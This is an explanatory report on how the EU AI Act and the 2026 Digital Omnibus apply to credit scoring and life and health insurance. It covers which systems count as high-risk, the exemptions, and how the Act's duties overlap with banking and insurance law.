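# How the EU AI Act treats financial institutions and financial supervisors

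## The AI Act, its dates, and the role of DG FISMA

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers AI in almost every sector, from hiring to border control, and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. Its list of high-risk uses includes two in finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for people in life and health insurance. Because banks and insurers are already subject to extensive EU financial law and have their own supervisors, the Act has special provisions for them. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance.

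### Risk tiers, providers and deployers

The Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. The first tier is banned. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine bans, including social scoring, manipulative AI and, since December 2026, apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. The second tier is high-risk systems, which firms may sell and use only under a long set of conditions. The third tier carries disclosure duties. People must know that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. The fourth tier, which includes most AI, faces no specific restrictions.

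An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone uses. That list includes credit assessment in point 5(b) and life and health insurance in point 5(c), both under a heading on access to essential services.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally under its own authority. If a credit bureau sells a scoring system to a bank, the bureau is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own scoring model for its own use is both. *Impact of AI on economy/finance/supervision* (Fimin, 2024), by an official of DG FISMA, the Commission's financial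 services department, lists the duties of each. Providers must run a risk management system, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, demonstrate conformity before launch, register the system in an EU database, and afterwards monitor it and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch for problems. They must also tell people when a high-risk system has informed a decision about them, and explain the decision on request.

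This apparatus comes from EU product law. *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (Mazzini and Bagni, 2023) traces it to the kind of law that already governs medical devices, with checks before sale, a CE mark, and authorities that inspect the market afterwards. (Mazzini worked on the Act at the Commission, though the article gives only personal views.) Banks already have rules on risk control and record-keeping, and a supervisor who checks them, so a plain application of the Act would have given a bank a second quality system and a second inspector for the same lending model. The legislators therefore treated some duties as met when a firm complies with matching financial law, let firms build others into existing procedures, and by default made financial supervisors the enforcers. Fimin called this a "special regime" and noted that it covers only institutions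 that EU financial law regulates. Her example of a firm outside it was the credit bureau, which faces the full set of rules.

The AI Act and financial services law can only partly substitute for each other. As the Commission later told Parliament, the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, while financial services law aims at financial stability. A credit-scoring model can predict defaults well enough to keep a bank safe and still treat some group of applicants unfairly.

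### How credit and insurance came onto the list

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and listed one financial use in Annex III, the assessment of a person's creditworthiness or credit score. Mazzini and Bagni sort AI in finance into systems that affect access to services, systems that personalise services (such as investment advice), and systems that affect only economic interests (such as high-frequency trading). The Commission picked credit scoring from the first group on the grounds that a score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a telephone contract, and that a model can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Mazzini and Bagni also place life and health insurance in the first group, but the 2021 proposal left insurance out.

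The proposal also exempted small providers that built scoring systems for their own use. Most of its special clauses were for banks, or "credit institutions" under Directive 2013/36/EU, the EU's main law on bank licensing and supervision. Only the clause on enforcement referred to financial institutions in general.

The Council, where the member states' governments sit, added insurance to the Act. Its telecommunications working party handled the file, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from the Slovenian presidency, records eight days of meetings between July and November 2021. A year later, governments were still arguing over which insurance applications to list. PYMNTS, a trade news site, called the issue a "heated topic" and reported last-minute changes by the Czech presidency. The Council adopted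 its position on 6 December 2022, with a new entry for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

The trade body Insurance Europe objected the same day. In *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022), it complained that, apart from a narrow entry on digital infrastructure, insurance was the only sector the Council had added without a proper impact assessment. Insurance Europe is an interested party, but EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, had also spoken against listing insurance, and Mazzini and Bagni describe the addition as a "political choice".

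The new entry meant that insurers could be providers of high-risk systems, so clauses written for banks alone made little sense. The Council replaced the references to credit institutions with a broad one to "Union financial services legislation". Parliament, which settled its position on 14 June 2023, also wanted insurance on the list but largely kept the banking references. Its insurance entry covered decisions on whether a person is eligible for health or life insurance, while the Council's covered risk assessment and pricing. Parliament also removed the exemption for small providers, arguing that the same activity should face the same rules, and narrowed the credit entry to exclude systems that detect financial fraud.

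Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the 2024 text combines parts of the Council's and Parliament's positions. The insurance entry follows the Council's wording, as does the extension of the special clauses from banks to financial institutions generally. The fraud exclusion came from Parliament. Negotiators dropped the exemption for small providers. The meaning of the Council's broad term "financial institution" remains unsettled. Before the deal, Mazzini and Bagni pointed out that EU law has several definitions of it in different laws, and they asked for guidance on which firms the clauses would cover.

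### DG FISMA beside DG CNECT

These clauses fall within DG FISMA's policy area, but DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, is responsible for the Act as a whole. DG CNECT includes the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models and acts as secretariat to the AI Board. Member states use the Board to coordinate how they apply the Act.

It is hard to establish what DG FISMA contributed to the 2021 draft. Commission departments routinely consult one another before a proposal goes out, so DG FISMA very probably commented on the banking clauses. But Mazzini and Bagni, whose article is close to an insider's account, attribute the choices to "the Commission" without distinguishing between departments.

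The best-documented piece of DG FISMA's work is a consultation that ran from 18 June to 13 September 2024, opening about six weeks before the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024) covers AI in general, then particular uses in banking, insurance, securities markets and asset management, and finally the AI Act itself. It has 43 questions, according to the law firm Freshfields' *AI in finance* (2024). Respondents had to score ten possible benefits, from fraud detection to customer service, and seventeen challenges, including bias, opacity, legal liability and a shortage of skills. One question was whether reliance on a few AI suppliers could lead to market concentration or herd behaviour. Banks had to say whether their own use of AI reduced or increased discrimination.

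In the same document, DG FISMA said it wanted help applying the Act and existing financial law, and did not intend the consultation to produce new duplicative requirements or rules that might stifle innovation. Consumer associations could reply, but it particularly welcomed views from firms that provide or use AI. The consultation is therefore a reasonable way to learn what firms find difficult, but a weaker way to learn how scoring affects the people scored.

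In May 2026, the European Commission's consultation page still had only the questionnaire and a privacy statement, with no summary of the findings or count of respondents. DG FISMA had promised a report only "depending on the progress made". Some organisations published their own answers. AFME (2024), which represents firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, argued that many of the risks of AI are not new. BETTER FINANCE (2024), a federation of investors and users of financial services, asked for clarity about AI outside the high-risk uses. These two replies are too few to infer what the others said, and without a report, nobody outside the Commission can tell how the answers have shaped its work.

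There is just as little public record of the work of the AI Board's subgroup on financial services. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), all the Board's planned subgroups were running by 24 March 2025, and the Board adopted terms of reference for the second batch that day, though the minutes do not name the groups. By early December 2026, the Board had met ten times, and the Commission's page of Board-endorsed documents included answers on how the Act fits with medical device law and several papers from the standards subgroup, but nothing from the financial services subgroup. The subgroup's members may have done useful work in private, but a bank's compliance officer cannot rely on unpublished work.

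The guidelines matter more because the Commission can use them to explain how the Act and financial law fit together. Freshfields wrote in 2024 that DG FISMA would follow up the consultation, the AI Office would draft the guidelines, and the two would hold joint workshops that autumn. DG FISMA thus contributes expertise to guidelines that another department writes. The European Banking Authority has separately compared the Act with banking law.

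### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

The European Parliament pressed for that guidance in a non-binding resolution of 25 November 2025, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*, which its economic affairs committee had prepared. Parliament's general view was that finance needs explanation of the rules more than new law. It judged existing financial rules "mainly sufficient" for AI as firms now use it, but worried that overlaps with the Act, and supervisors who read the same rules differently, were creating legal uncertainty and slowing adoption.

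Parliament asked the Commission for clear and practical guidance on how financial law applies to AI, written in consultation with supervisors and stakeholders. It wanted the Commission and national authorities to find and fix inconsistencies, including through the Omnibus then in preparation. It also asked what the duty to ensure "AI literacy" among staff required of financial firms, and whether AI-specific test environments would help them. Finally, it asked whether a bank whose AI model runs on an outside supplier's infrastructure could carry out the exit plans that EU rules on digital resilience require.

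The European Commission replied in friendly, mostly general terms in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). It promised further guidance on how the Act interacts with financial services law, without giving a date, and continued work with the European supervisory authorities on consistent interpretation. It also noted that it must review Annex III every year and can add to the two financial uses listed there if evidence of high risk appears. On dependence on suppliers, it pointed to the existing resilience rules but did not address the question about exit plans.

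The Omnibus settled the question of AI literacy for all sectors. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The legislators also set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits together with product safety law, but they set no deadline for guidelines on financial law.

### The new dates and the old models

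The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for credit and insurance were due to start. These are the dates that now matter:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the parts with their own dates |
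| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including credit and insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The sixteen-month postponement sets fixed new dates for the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of providers and deployers.

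Many scoring models now in use may remain exempt from the duties even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the bans apply regardless. The exemption covers "operators", which include deployers as well as providers, so it applies to both the bank that uses an old model and the company that built it. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

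The Omnibus clarified that, for products sold in many copies, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the EU market or entered service. For example, if a software company sells a credit-scoring system to one lender in October 2027, it can keep selling it to other lenders in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including the conformity assessment.

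The exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders re-estimate scoring models as new repayment data come in, and sometimes add variables or switch to another type of algorithm. Switching from a simple scorecard to a neural network looks like a new design, while a routine update of the weights probably does not, and many changes fall between the two. A recital of the 2024 Act equates significant change with "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its original conformity assessment. An exempt model never had a conformity assessment, so that part of the definition is of little help. Lenders have a commercial reason to keep updating their models, since a model that adapts slowly to the economy predicts badly. Exempt models are therefore likely to lose their exemption over time, at a speed that depends on how strictly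 supervisors interpret "significant".

The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without good reason. Harmonised standards show a provider how to meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, a bank that had to be ready in August 2026 would have had to devise its own methods for testing data and documenting models, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

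The objection to the delay is that borrowers and policyholders must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's safeguards while, according to Parliament, AI credit scoring is already prevalent and increasing. The delay also means that more systems are exempt, because the cut-off date in Article 111(2) moved with the start date. A scoring model that enters service in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old timetable, but is now exempt until someone redesigns it. This seems the more serious drawback, since the exemption has no end date for such a model. Loan applicants still have some protection in the meantime, because consumer and data protection rules continue to apply in full. But a lender that wants to keep a model outside the Act's high-risk duties now has until 1 December 2027 to put it into service.

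## Which credit and insurance systems count as high-risk

A bank's or insurer's software is high-risk if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and its intended purpose falls under point 5(b) or 5(c) of Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts systems whose task is minor enough, unless they profile individuals. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that banks have paid particular attention to point 5(b) because they already face strict rules on the models they use.

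The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the fullest answers. Stakeholders could comment until 23 July, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version since. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), dated 24 November, covers a new draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but mentions no final classification guidelines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the Commission's deadline as 1 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties start. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and a companion part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Supervisors will probably follow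 the guidelines anyway, so a bank that departs from them will need a good argument.

### From software to purpose

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers a neural network that learned to predict default from a million past loans, but not a program that follows a credit manager's rule to reject every applicant below a certain income, since that program infers nothing. It is less clear whether the definition covers logistic regression, a simple statistical method that lenders have used for decades.

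If the software is an AI system, its classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that evidence of this purpose includes the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any promotional material. A vendor therefore cannot avoid high-risk classification by calling its product a customer insight platform in the manual if it advertises it as a scoring tool. The firm adds that one high-risk function among several makes the whole system high-risk. For credit scores, however, the Commission would limit the compliance check to the high-risk purpose.

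Applied to nine common cases, before any exemption, the draft gives these results:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a mortgage applicant | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness for an essential service |
| Tool that only sets loan prices | No | Point 5(b) does not cover pricing alone |
| Fraud detection in lending | No | Point 5(b) excludes it, if fraud is the main purpose |
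| Anti-money-laundering check | Normally no | It does not assess creditworthiness, though a combined system may |
| Company loan backed by the owner | No | The company is the main beneficiary |
| Loan to a sole trader | Yes, if the system uses personal data | A sole trader is a natural person, but the draft excludes systems that use only business data |
| Risk assessment or pricing for life cover | Yes | Point 5(c) |
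| Risk assessment or pricing for motor cover | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance |
| Handling of health insurance claims | No | It neither assesses risk nor sets a premium |

### Credit

The Act does not define creditworthiness or credit score. The Commission interprets evaluating creditworthiness as assessing a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations, whether for a loan or a service. A credit score represents that creditworthiness and can be a number, a ranking or a label. Both can draw on financial data, such as income and payment history, or on demographic data, such as age, education and place of residence. A system that either evaluates creditworthiness or produces a credit score is high-risk, so a credit agency's scoring system qualifies even when another company, such as a bank or a telephone operator, uses the score to make the decision.

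Point 5(b) does not cover a tool that only calculates interest rates, even if the tool uses a credit score. An integrated system that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate is covered. This distinction is easy to apply but hard to justify from the borrower's perspective, because a high enough rate amounts to a refusal, and the Commission accepts that scores can directly influence rates. Building the pricing tool separately has limited benefit for the lender, though, because the scoring model that feeds it remains high-risk.

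The heading above point 5(b) refers to essential services, and the Commission reads this as limiting the point to those services. Ordinary loans, mortgages, credit card limits, bank accounts and payment services count as essential, but share purchases, margin trading, premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel do not. A provider that wants to rely on this limit must show the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, that its system is solely for non-essential services. Few general lenders are likely to benefit, because a bank that already scores applicants for personal loans has little reason to build a second model for leisure or travel loans.

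Much of the work around a loan is also outside point 5(b), including marketing, help with the application form, complaints handling and the valuation of collateral. Monitoring existing loans is outside it too, if the bank does this solely for internal prudential purposes. An early-warning model used only for the bank's risk reports would meet that condition. If the bank also used the model to decide whether to extend a customer's credit line, it would be evaluating creditworthiness, which point 5(b) covers.

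The exclusion of business lending is less clear. Point 5(b) concerns natural persons, so a system that scores companies from their balance sheets falls outside it. But the Commission also excludes an assessment of the owner who backs a company's loan. This reading is generous to lenders, because an owner who has given a personal guarantee can lose a house if the company fails. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity, yet in its example a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside point 5(b) if it uses only business data. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a sole trader's business generally has no legal existence apart from the trader, who owes its debts personally. Unless the final version settles the point, a provider whose system uses data from the trader's private account should assume that the system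 is high-risk.

### Insurance, and the missing fraud exclusion

The Commission takes "risk assessment" in point 5(c) to mean evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, and on what terms, such as exclusions and deductibles. "Pricing" means the methods and criteria that determine the premium. The Act joins the two with "and", but the Commission treats either as sufficient because a risk assessment alone can lead to a refusal. A tool that only sets prices is therefore high-risk in health insurance, but not in lending.

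Pricing by group also counts as high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a system that sets each member's premium by predicting the risk group's yearly medical costs and adding expenses and a profit margin. A product design tool is not high-risk if it does not evaluate individuals, even if it recommends pricing models for particular customer segments. Insurers may find it difficult to distinguish designing a price for a segment from pricing a risk group.

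The Commission defines life and health insurance mostly by reference to Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law. Its definition includes accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and life policies that pay off a loan when the borrower dies, but excludes insurance-based investment products. Unit-linked policies, whose value depends on investment funds, can fit both the included and excluded categories because they are a class of life insurance under Solvency II and usually also insurance-based investment products.

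Claims handling is outside point 5(c), although the Commission concedes that it can affect what a policyholder receives from the insurance. A refused claim can matter more to a patient than a higher premium. The wording of point 5(c) still supports the Commission's reading, because checking whether a policy covers an operation is neither risk assessment nor pricing.

The credit entry expressly excludes fraud detection, but the insurance entry does not. The Commission gives no policy reason for this, and the most likely explanation is that the exclusion came from Parliament and the insurance entry from the Council. The omission makes less practical difference than it seems to, because a separate system that only detects insurance fraud does not assess risk or set premiums and so needs no exclusion. But if fraud detection is a feature of an underwriting system, that whole system is high-risk.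 In lending, a tool that detects forged payslips stays outside the high-risk category even if its output feeds into the credit assessment.

### The Article 6(3) exemption and the human reviewer

A provider can exempt a system that falls under point 5(b) or 5(c) if the system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
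- it detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider itself judges whether the exemption applies. The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that it could be narrower than many providers expect.

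The Commission gives no example of an exempt system in its chapters on credit and insurance, but its examples from public benefits include a tool that translates applications and one that summarises medical reports which the case handler must review anyway. By analogy, a bank could probably exempt software that sorts uploaded payslips into folders or turns them into structured data. It could not exempt software that ranks the documents or marks some as less useful, because that involves judging the evidence.

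A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring meets this definition, as does a model that estimates how likely a life insurance applicant is to die within ten years. The exemption is therefore of almost no use for scoring and underwriting models, and matters mainly for the tools around them. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by dividing a model into small modules. If the parts together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, including when AI agents pass the work between them.

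Adding a human reviewer does not change the result either. If a model recommends refusing a mortgage and a loan officer makes the final decision, the model is still high-risk because its purpose is still to evaluate creditworthiness. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight took a system out of the category. The officer's role matters only as evidence of how limited the software's task is. If the officer assesses the file and the software only finds the relevant page of the bank's lending policy, the software's task may be preparatory. A specific recommendation about the applicant is not preparatory, however carefully the officer checks it.

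A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in the EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in the Digital Omnibus but kept the duty to register.

### Are simple models covered?

In logistic regression, the probability p that a borrower defaults follows the formula

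ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the borrower, such as income or the number of missed payments, and each b is a weight that the lender estimates from past loans. Anyone with the formula can see how each fact affects the score. If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each additional missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default.

In its opinion of 13 March on the draft Omnibus, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) asked for an express exclusion from the high-risk category for generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, when lenders use them for credit scoring. Its main argument is that these models have a limited and stable set of parameters, so they lack the "black-box" character that the Act's stricter requirements are meant to address. It added that banks have long used them under close prudential supervision,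 and that further duties would bring costs without materially reducing risk. The ECB already exempts these models from the stricter expectations it applies to complex capital models. It would not extend the exclusion to a regression that forms part of a more complex AI system.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 on the definition of an AI system partly support the ECB. They exclude certain systems that improve or approximate traditional optimisation methods, on the grounds that these do not go beyond basic data processing, and they name linear and logistic regression as examples. But the passage is about optimisation, and a lender uses a scorecard to predict how a person will behave. The ECB pointed to the passage as a place where the Commission could clarify the matter, which suggests that it did not think the passage settled it. If a model is not an AI system, none of the Act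 applies to it, including the ban on social scoring, whereas an exception in Annex III would remove only the high-risk duties.

The argument for keeping simple models in the high-risk category starts from the Act's classification of systems by purpose rather than technique. The Commission justifies listing credit scoring partly by the danger of discrimination, and a transparent model can discriminate too. If borrowers from one district defaulted more often because earlier lenders had charged them more, a regression that includes postcode will score applicants from that district lower. The postcode's weight is visible, but this helps applicants only if someone has a duty to check it. The objection that compliance is expensive is also weaker for transparent models, because a bank can test and document a scorecard with twenty variables far more easily than a neural network.

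The ECB's case is strong on opacity but weak on discrimination. Its point about existing supervision applies to banks but not to credit bureaus, which use the same methods without a prudential supervisor. The European Parliament and Council did not act on the ECB's request and left both the definition of an AI system and Annex III unchanged in the Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's May 2026 review also found no immediate need to change Annex III. The draft classification guidelines make no exception for simple models in credit scoring. A lender can still argue that its logistic scorecard is not an AI system, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument succeeding.

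### Capital models that also approve loans

With their supervisor's approval, banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under this "internal ratings-based approach", a model estimates, for example, how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Under recital 58 of the Act, AI systems that calculate capital requirements as EU law provides should not count as high-risk. But Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation allows a bank to use internal ratings for this purpose only if they also play an essential role in approving credit. This "use test" is meant to stop a bank from showing its supervisor one model and lending on the basis of another. As a result, models that calculate capital requirements usually also inform lending decisions.

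The Commission's treatment of the overlap depends on whether the bank has one system or two. If a single system both calculates capital and scores applicants, it is high-risk, whichever purpose is the main one. If the bank has two systems, only the scoring system is high-risk, even when one uses the other's output as an input. The same applies to insurers, whose internal models face a similar use test under Article 120 of Solvency II. Whether there are one or two systems depends on the components, objectives, inputs and outputs in each case.

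This gives banks a reason to separate their capital models from their scoring models, since a capital model that is too close to the scoring model becomes high-risk. But a bank that separates them too far may fail the use test. The approach also fits poorly with the Commission's own rule that components which jointly influence a decision form one system. If a capital model's default estimate is the main input to a thin scoring layer, that rule suggests the two form one high-risk system, while the passage on internal models suggests they are two systems. In the Commission's example of two systems, the scoring model differs from the capital model "in some elements", but the Commission does not indicate how much difference is enough.

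The Commission is more helpful on model changes. While a bank waits for its supervisor to approve a change to an approved model, it can run the changed version in a test environment without putting it into service under the Act. The Commission also partly answers when a significant design change ends an older scoring model's exemption. It says the definition of a material change in prudential law "will be relevant". Banks know that definition well, but it is used to supervise capital. A new variable could change which applicants a bank rejects while barely affecting its capital requirement.

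The ECB, which wrote two months before the draft appeared, was more concerned that two authorities examining such closely linked models could give conflicting guidance. The prudential supervisor assesses the capital model, and the market surveillance authority assesses the scoring model. If place of residence predicts default but is also a proxy for ethnic origin, the prudential supervisor might object to removing it because the capital estimate would become less accurate, while the market surveillance authority might object to keeping it. The ECB asked for better exchange of information between the authorities but acknowledged that this would not remove the root cause, and it expected them to examine each model at different times. The Commission's draft helps a bank work out which of its systems is high-risk but does not cover what to do if the two authorities disagree about that system.

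## Which duties merge with financial law and which do not

A bank or insurer with a high-risk system can meet some of its duties by following the financial law that already binds it, and can handle others within its existing procedures and records. The remaining duties apply to it as they would to a software company. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left the clauses for financial institutions unchanged. The main duties sort as follows:

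| Duty | Relief | What the firm must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Art. 17(4)) | Following financial governance rules counts as compliance | Have procedures for risk management, later monitoring and incident reports |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Art. 26(5)) | Following financial governance rules counts as compliance | Probably still report dangers and suspend use |
| Incident reporting (Art. 73(9)) | Fewer incidents to report, if equivalent reporting rules apply | Report breaches of fundamental rights law |
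| Explaining decisions (Art. 86) | None needed where other EU law gives the same right | Explain in all other cases |
| Risk management (Art. 9(10)) | May form part of existing procedures | Cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Technical documentation (Art. 18(3)) | Kept with financial-law records | Write all the required content |
| Logs (Arts. 19(2), 26(6)) | Kept with financial-law records | Build a system that records events |
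| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72(4)) | May form part of existing plans | Match the Act's level of protection |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Art. 27(4)) | May reuse a data protection assessment | Fill the gaps and notify the authority |
| Data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity (Arts. 10, 14, 15) | None in financial law | Everything |

### Where financial law counts as compliance

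Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures with thirteen elements. A financial institution that follows its sector's internal governance rules is treated as having ten of those elements. The exceptions are risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

For banks, those governance rules start from Article 74 of Directive 2013/36/EU, which requires clear lines of responsibility, processes for managing risk and adequate internal controls. Unlike Article 17 of the Act, it does not mention procedures for labelling or cleaning training data, so the concession does relieve banks of a requirement. However, it only spares them a second set of procedures, and the data must still meet the Act's standards. Article 17(4) also requires firms to take harmonised standards into account, but does not explain how a bank should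 do this for a quality management system it does not have to set up.

The relief for deployers is harder to interpret. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor the system, to warn the provider and the authority and suspend use if the system presents a risk, and to report serious incidents. Financial institutions fulfil "the monitoring obligation" by following the governance rules in financial law. That phrase could cover all of these duties or only routine monitoring. The narrower reading seems better, because warning an authority and suspending a system are different acts from monitoring it. Under the broader reading, a bank could keep using a scoring model it knew was discriminatory without telling anyone.

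The relief on incident reporting makes little difference in lending. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A provider already subject to equivalent reporting rules needs to report only the breaches of fundamental rights law. The most likely equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on IT risk in finance, which requires firms to report major IT incidents. But the incident a credit-scoring model is most likely to cause is unlawful discrimination, which the bank must still report, normally within 15 days. If the breach is "widespread", which broadly means that it harms people in several member states, the limit is two days.

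### Using existing procedures and files

Article 9(10) lets a bank combine the Act's risk management with its own, but the two cover different risks. A bank's credit risk team estimates how much the bank could lose if the model is wrong. Under Article 9, the provider must assess how the model could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must consider vulnerable groups and foreseeable misuse. This requires a new analysis, though the same committee can review both.

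Financial institutions must keep the technical documentation and logs with the files that financial law requires. This determines where the records are kept but does not change what they must contain. Article 18 sets a ten-year retention period for the documentation, and the clause for financial institutions does not clearly shorten it. Logs must normally be kept for at least six months.

Post-market monitoring means collecting data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. Banks already compare predicted with actual defaults, and they can extend that exercise to meet this duty if it achieves an equivalent level of protection. Besides predictive accuracy, they would have to check things like whether errors have started to fall more heavily on one group of applicants. In the Omnibus, the European Union dropped the binding template for monitoring plans and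 required the Commission to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start.

Most private companies are exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment, including private employers that use AI to screen job applicants, but deployers of AI systems for credit scoring or life and health insurance must carry one out. Before first use, the deployer must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the firm will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, deployers have been able to refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. This relief comes entirely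 from data protection law, not financial law.

### The duties with no relief

In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which issues guidance to banks and their supervisors, compared the Act's high-risk duties with EU banking and payments law, using credit scoring as its test case. For each duty, it looked for matching provisions and graded the overlap on a four-step scale. It told DG FISMA that it had found no significant contradictions. It also pointed out that the Act gives no relief from its duties on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, although DORA and banking law cover much of the same ground.

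Some duties in financial law clearly overlap with those in the AI Act. Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use statistical models to calculate capital must vet the input data, use representative data, validate the models regularly and have people review the results. DORA requires financial firms to protect their IT systems, detect anomalies and test their defences. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on granting loans, banks should also detect and prevent bias in automated credit models.

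A bank that follows all of this will have much, but not all, of the evidence that the AI Act requires. For example, Article 174 requires the data to represent the bank's actual borrowers. Article 10 of the AI Act requires them to suit the people on whom the bank intends to use the system, who for a scoring model are applicants. The bank has no repayment data on applicants it rejected. If it used to reject most applicants from one district, its data could be fine for calculating capital but poor for deciding who deserves a loan. A rule that treated compliance with Article 174 as compliance with Article 10 would hide this problem.

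The case for relief is stronger on cybersecurity, because an attack on a scoring model endangers both the bank and its customers. Systems that meet certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, already count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. However, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market, so it will usually not cover a model that a bank builds for its own use. DORA has no equivalent clause, though it could cover most of the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements other than those on attacks particular to AI, such as corrupting the training data.

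### A bank that builds its own credit model

Suppose a bank develops a model for consumer loans of up to €20,000 and puts it into service in January 2028. The bank is both provider and deployer under the AI Act. Its governance policies cover most of the quality management system. Its model development file and validation report supply much of the technical documentation, its DORA files describe the security controls, and its data protection assessment covers part of the fundamental rights assessment.

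Work on bias is likely to be the largest addition. The bank must examine its data for possible discrimination and take measures to prevent it. It can compare results by age and sex with data it already holds. Ethnic origin and health are harder, because the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted and which already applies, lets providers use them only to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The permission is of little immediate help to a bank that has never collected its customers' ethnic origin. The Consumer Credit Directive still bars lenders from using such data to assess an applicant.

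The bank must also design the system so that staff can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. The Act does not require an employee to approve every loan. The provider must write instructions for use that state the model's accuracy and known weaknesses. Here the bank is the provider, so its modelling team writes them for its lending department.

Article 43(2) requires providers of credit and insurance systems to assess the systems themselves, so no outside body has to approve the model. The bank checks its quality management system, documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE mark and registers the system. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but the people checking the model work for the company that wants to use it. The Commission can later require outside assessors through a delegated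 act, a type of secondary legislation.

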